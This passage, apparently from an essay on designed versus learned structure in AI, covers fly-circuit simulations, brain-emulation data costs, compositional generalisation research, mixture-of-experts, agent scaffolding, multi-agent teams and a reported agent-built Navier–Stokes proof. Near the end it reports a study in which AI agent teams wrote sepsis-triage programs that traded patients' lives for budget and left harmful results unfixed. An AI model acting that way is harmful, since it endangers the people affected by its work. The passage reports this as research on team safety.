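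If the circuit failed with probability p on each test, it would pass all 32 with probability (1 − p)³². That falls to 5% when p is about 0.09, so passing all 32 lets Mahdavi and colleagues be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 9%. They "certify" the circuit in this sense, which does not guarantee a good rhythm every time. In the worst test, the score fell by 0.33.

The certificate also applies only to the simulator, so it doesn't show that a living fly could walk with these neurons. Motor neurons can fire rhythmically without coordinating the legs for walking, as in Muñoz Arias's models. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't try every possible set of three interneurons, so a different small circuit might work too.

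Within those limits, this is good evidence for abstraction. Someone who needs only the rhythm can drop about 97% of the simulated neurons, but the smaller circuit may lose other abilities. It reportedly no longer changes its frequency when the stimulus gets stronger, so it would fail a task that required the fly to speed up.

To test this dependence, Mahdavi and colleagues searched for small circuits for two tasks. One required a strong average rhythm, and the other required enough of the motor neurons to oscillate individually. Besides the neurons that every circuit had to keep, the search selected ten for the first task and four for the second, with only three in common. The 148-neuron circuit passes the first task with just three neurons beyond the mandatory ones, so some of the ten were unnecessary and the comparison exaggerates the difference.

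The number of neurons a model needs also depends on how accurate it must be. In a simple model of the whole MaleCNS, Mahdavi and colleagues tested how many of its 176,422 neurons they could remove without changing the response of the motor neurons too much. The best circuit they found kept 113,578 neurons when they allowed a loss of 0.05, and 18,845 when they allowed 0.5. Almost all of those 18,845 were sensory and motor neurons that the search could not remove. A claim that a model needs a certain number of neurons means little without a task and a tolerance, as does a claim of functional equivalence, and for AGI the range of tasks is very broad.

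### Data for larger brains

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell the cells apart. The best worm recordings cover about half of the neurons. They recommend collecting wiring and activity data from the same individual, but very few datasets include both. One project recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. It has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

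More recordings would help, but a great many might be needed. One team trained artificial networks on the neural activity of 284 worms and could predict about 20 seconds ahead. From how quickly the predictions improved, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting nine times as far would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would not explain how the worm's senses and body affect its neural activity.

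The table gives estimates for larger brains from the 2025 report and from an essay by its project lead, Max Schons, for Asimov Press.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest piece imaged at the level of synapses | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain) | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007%) |
| Storage for images of the whole brain | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2,000–2,800 exabytes |
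| Data from recording every neuron 200 times a second | 14 billion values a second | 17 trillion values a second |
| GPUs to run a simple model | about 20 | about 20,000 |
| Cost of a first connectome | a few hundred million dollars | about $100 billion |

Many laboratories could obtain twenty GPUs, but the recordings are out of reach. The largest recordings today measure about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second, which gives 20 million values a second. Recording a whole mouse brain at the rate in the table would require 700 times as many values a second, and a human brain 860,000 times as many.

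Wiring data are improving faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that correcting errors in a map of the mouse brain by hand would cost $7–21 billion. Google has since released software that reduces this work about eightyfold. Schons thinks researchers could produce an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, for around $100 million. He estimates that a first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is less than his current price for the human connectome alone, so his estimate depends on mapping becoming much cheaper.

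Even a cheap connectome would leave the cells' properties unknown, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal for the foreseeable future. This is another reason they want to start with small animals, where researchers could learn rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, then apply them to larger brains. Nobody has yet made such predictions for a whole nervous system, even the worm's.

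## Designed and learned structure in current AI systems

Critics of neuron simulation agree that AGI does not need simulated ion channels, but they disagree about where its organisation should come from. Advocates of modules want engineers to design it, while Sutton wants search and learning to find it. Today's AI systems contain both designed and learned structure. People design a network's architecture, such as the order of attention and feed-forward steps in a transformer. Training sets the weights, which may contain structure that nobody planned. People also write most of the software around the model, which can give it a memory, tools, a plan or other agents to work with. Researchers can often change one of these parts while keeping the rest fixed to test what each contributes.

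### "Jump twice"

Someone who learns the made-up verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation, and critics have long argued that neural networks lack it. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the example into a test called SCAN, with 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into actions, such as LTURN JUMP for "jump left".

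In the best-known version, the network trains on "run", "run twice", "walk twice" and every other command without "jump", but it sees "jump" only by itself. It then has to carry out "jump twice". If A(x) stands for the actions that command x requires, the rule for "twice" is

A(x twice) = A(x) A(x)

A learner that has found the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times can substitute "jump" for x and get JUMP JUMP. But a network could fit the training data just as well by learning that "run twice" means RUN RUN and "walk twice" means WALK WALK, without learning what "twice" means in general.

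The early networks seem to have done something like that. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard type for language, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. The best score was about 1% on the "jump" test and 20.8% on commands that needed more actions than any in training. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes this kind of generalisation as fuzzy and based on similarity. Other networks did somewhat better. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) got some generalisation from well-tuned models with attention, and *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks beat recurrent ones, although their errors followed no rule.

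Researchers have since solved the "jump" test by changing the architecture and by changing the training. In *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019), Li, Zhao and colleagues changed the architecture so that the network keeps two representations of a command. One determines which word to act on at each step, and the other turns that word into an action, so whatever the network learns about "twice" applies to any verb. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this works because the network's layout matches the structure of the task and each part keeps only the information it needs.

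In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a standard transformer but changed the training. They gave it many small exercises, each with a few worked examples, and changed the words' meanings from one exercise to the next. Memorising that "jump" means JUMP was useless, because it might mean WALK in the next exercise. The network had to learn to work out a word's meaning from the examples and combine it with others. It passed the "jump" test but failed every item on the test with longer sequences.

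In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) solved the longer sequences without changing a language model's architecture or weights. They prompted the model to break each command into shorter ones, translate the shortest first and build up from there. The same model got only 16% right when asked to reason step by step without this decomposition.

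| Where the researchers added structure | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (Li and colleagues, 2019) | "Jump" | 98.8% |
| Training (Lake and Baroni, 2023) | "Jump" | at least 99.7% |
| Training (Lake and Baroni, 2023) | Longer sequences | 0% |
| Prompting (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) | Longer sequences | 99.7% |

All these researchers knew what SCAN required before they chose a method, so their results are weak evidence about tasks whose structure nobody knows. The results do refute the strong claim that neural networks can't generalise compositionally. Lake and Baroni's second result is particularly strong evidence against it, because the transformer had no built-in rule for combining words.

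### More data or more varied data

If Sutton is right, networks should eventually learn composition from ordinary training at a large enough scale. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested this with images. In such a test, a model might see red cars and blue boats in training and then have to recognise a blue car. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations. More images of the same combinations did not fix this, but performance improved when the training data included more concepts and more of their combinations.

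Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) were more optimistic in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*. They found that increasing the data and network size was enough for networks to generalize compositionally, provided the training tasks covered the range of possible tasks well. When a network succeeded, they could also read the separate components of a task from its internal activity.

These results are consistent with each other. Training on a million pictures of red cars does not push a network to separate "red" from "car", but adding red boats and blue cars does. Ordinary text has plenty of this variety, which may be why large language models combine ideas much better than the early SCAN results would suggest. Planning for the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, as GPT-6 Astra did, would be hard without some compositional ability. Astra's success is less precise evidence than a SCAN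 score, though, because nobody controlled what Astra had seen in training. Sutton can claim most of this as support, but more computing power helps much less if the data are repetitive.

### Modules inside trained networks

A network that composes well might have learned its own modules. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) looked for such modules by searching for the smallest set of weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task. In one experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers that arrived through separate inputs. It learned addition twice, with largely separate weights, whereas an engineer would write one adding routine and use it for both pairs.

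*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) reports stronger evidence for learned modules. It used a similar method on tasks that combine two simpler ones, and often found a subnetwork for each subtask. Removing one subnetwork impaired its own subtask and left the other mostly intact.

Both studies used small networks or narrow tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features (recurring patterns of activity) for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore computed the state as an intermediate result and used it to find the capital, much as one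 module passes a result to another. It also used some of the same features for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

The experiment is convincing because Lindsey and colleagues changed the intermediate result and correctly predicted the new answer. However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An engineer also couldn't replace the Texas features with an improved version, as they could with a designed part, because the same artificial neurons contribute to many other features. Training seems to produce reusable steps in some places and duplicated or entangled ones in others.

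### Mixture-of-experts

Many large language models have parts called experts, which sound like modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller networks replace the single feed-forward network in some or all layers, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The process has four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a set of learned weights to give each expert a score. Suppose there are four experts, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.
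2. It keeps the highest scores, here the top two, and ignores the other experts.
3. It turns those scores into shares that add up to 1. The first expert's share is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73, so the second gets 0.27.
4. Both experts process the vector. The layer multiplies each result by its share, adds them together and passes the total on.

The next such layer has its own experts and its own router, which chooses again for each token. Training adjusts the routers and experts together, usually with some pressure to spread tokens evenly among the experts. Otherwise a few experts could get nearly all the tokens, and the rest would hardly learn.

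The main benefit of a mixture-of-experts design is less computation per token. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so it uses only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion weights at a time.

These experts have a clear interface, since each takes in a vector and returns one, but they don't have a defined job. When Mixtral's developers checked which experts handled text from mathematics, biology and philosophy, they found no obvious division by subject. The choice of expert depended more on syntax, such as the indentation in code. Mixtral's experts are therefore not modules in the functional sense, since there is no biology expert that someone could replace to improve the model's biology.

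Developers can make experts more modular by changing how they train them. FlexOlmo, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, has experts that different organisations can train separately on private data. A user can later leave one out without retraining the others. People chose each expert's training data, but training still determined how the expert represents that data.

### The same model with different software

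*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the software around a model could once affect its performance. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix real faults in software projects. It fixed 11% of them with an ordinary command line, and 18% with simpler commands for searching and viewing files and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors.

A year later, many of the same developers released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and returns to the ordinary command line. With newer models, it solved over 74% of the problems on a related test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ and newer models may have seen some of them in training. Even so, the special commands had largely made up for weaknesses that later models didn't have.

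Other software still makes a large difference. Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept more of its earlier reasoning. A stronger model may need less help editing files, but it still can't use earlier reasoning that the software has deleted.

### One agent or several

Splitting a job among several agents is the form of designed organisation closest to what Minsky and Drexler had in mind. A team usually does more computation than one agent, which can skew a comparison between them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns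 and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a lead agent and some direct discussion between members.

The table shows how the teams' success rates compared with a single agent's.

| Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% better |
| Finding information on the web | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Office tasks | 11% worse to 6% better |
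| Command-line tasks | 19% worse to 2% better |
| Fixing software faults | 2% to 15% worse |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 39% to 70% worse |

In financial analysis, agents could study regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time, and a lead agent could combine the results. The average score rose from 35% for one agent to 63% for a centralised team. In *Minecraft*, a game in which players build objects from blocks, the steps of a plan depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages used up computation that the team needed for planning.

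Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests teams should become less useful for a given job as models improve. But the formula behind this threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, a single agent found the right web information only 32% of the time, well below the threshold, yet teams did little better.

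Results are similar on reasoning problems in which each step depends on the last. When Tran and Kiela (2026) held the number of reasoning tokens constant in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, single agents matched or beat teams across three families of models. They think many reported advantages of teams come from extra computation, though they expect a team to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of a long context. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) holds that when agents work with a user, it is the team's advantage that needs to be shown.

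### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The most impressive result from a team of agents came in September 2026 and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. A system of OpenAI agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, confirmed the result.

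OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes part of how the company divided the work among AI agents. On 1 September, OpenAI assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

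Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the new solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

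The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they apparently did far more work separately than in conversation. OpenAI does not describe how the agents in the winning group divided the work, whether they had fixed roles, or how many contributed to the proof.

It also gives no result for a single agent or a smaller team with the same budget, so we can't tell how much the organisation helped. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about 100 years for a single agent at the same speed. Kim and colleagues matched computation rather than time, and the team's greatest advantage here may have been finishing in four days. The model may have mattered more than the team, since OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

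The agents also built on human mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, they relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic also relied heavily on it while working on related problems with AI. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the pair had spent almost a year on these problems before a breakthrough in August. Rumours of their work prompted OpenAI's effort, and Buckmaster has questioned whether his use of OpenAI's tools helped its model. OpenAI says it did not look at his work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from his sessions helped improve its models.

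Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is a lot for one proof but a small fraction of what it costs to train a leading model.

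### Errors between the parts

A proof in Lean suits a large team of agents because a computer can reject bad work from any of them, but most jobs have no such check. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures at a factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for teams whose lead agent checked the results. These figures measure wasted effort rather than wrong answers, and the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

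Clear interfaces seem to help agents work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and replies, but have more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The best remedy depended on the setting. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, while group food orders went better when the software stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages.

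A team can also fail when every agent does its job properly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which meant that a program within budget could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis.

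A single agent usually put more weight on lives than a team of eight coders and a manager who divided the program into eight parts. A more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

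On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all the models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to fix a harmful result when they saw one. The gap shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

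Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This goes against the usual idea of a module. The coders had mostly stayed within their defined jobs, as a modular design requires, and nobody's job covered the behaviour of the whole program. Simon's watchmaker could join finished assemblies without looking inside them, but safety in this task depended on how the parts worked together.

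### Why a hybrid settles little

Stronger models have made some structure unnecessary, such as SWE-agent's special commands or a fixed division of a short plan. Most of this structure did part of the model's reasoning for it, so its loss of value is what one would expect from Sutton's argument. The structure that still helps tends to supply something a model can't get from better weights alone, such as a record of earlier work, many attempts at once, or an independent check on a proof. This pattern is based on only a few cases, and developers could still train models to manage their own memory or organise their own teams.

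A supporter of Sutton could count the Navier–Stokes effort as a learned system searching on a huge scale, since nobody built a theory of fluids into the agents' software. But people chose the problems, assigned the opposing versions, moved the agents when one result looked promising and shared the best ideas between groups. Sutton's general methods don't explain how much those choices mattered.

The agents were copies of one general model, and any of them could have worked on any of the problems, so they differed more in their assignments than in their abilities. In LeCun's design, by contrast, different parts handle perception, prediction and planning, and each of Drexler's services has a narrow task. Supporters of modules can still point to the defined interfaces between the agents, Codex and Lean.

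Partway through the effort, OpenAI finished improving its model through more training and switched the agents to the new version. The surrounding system kept working, which is the main practical advantage Simon claimed for building from replaceable parts.
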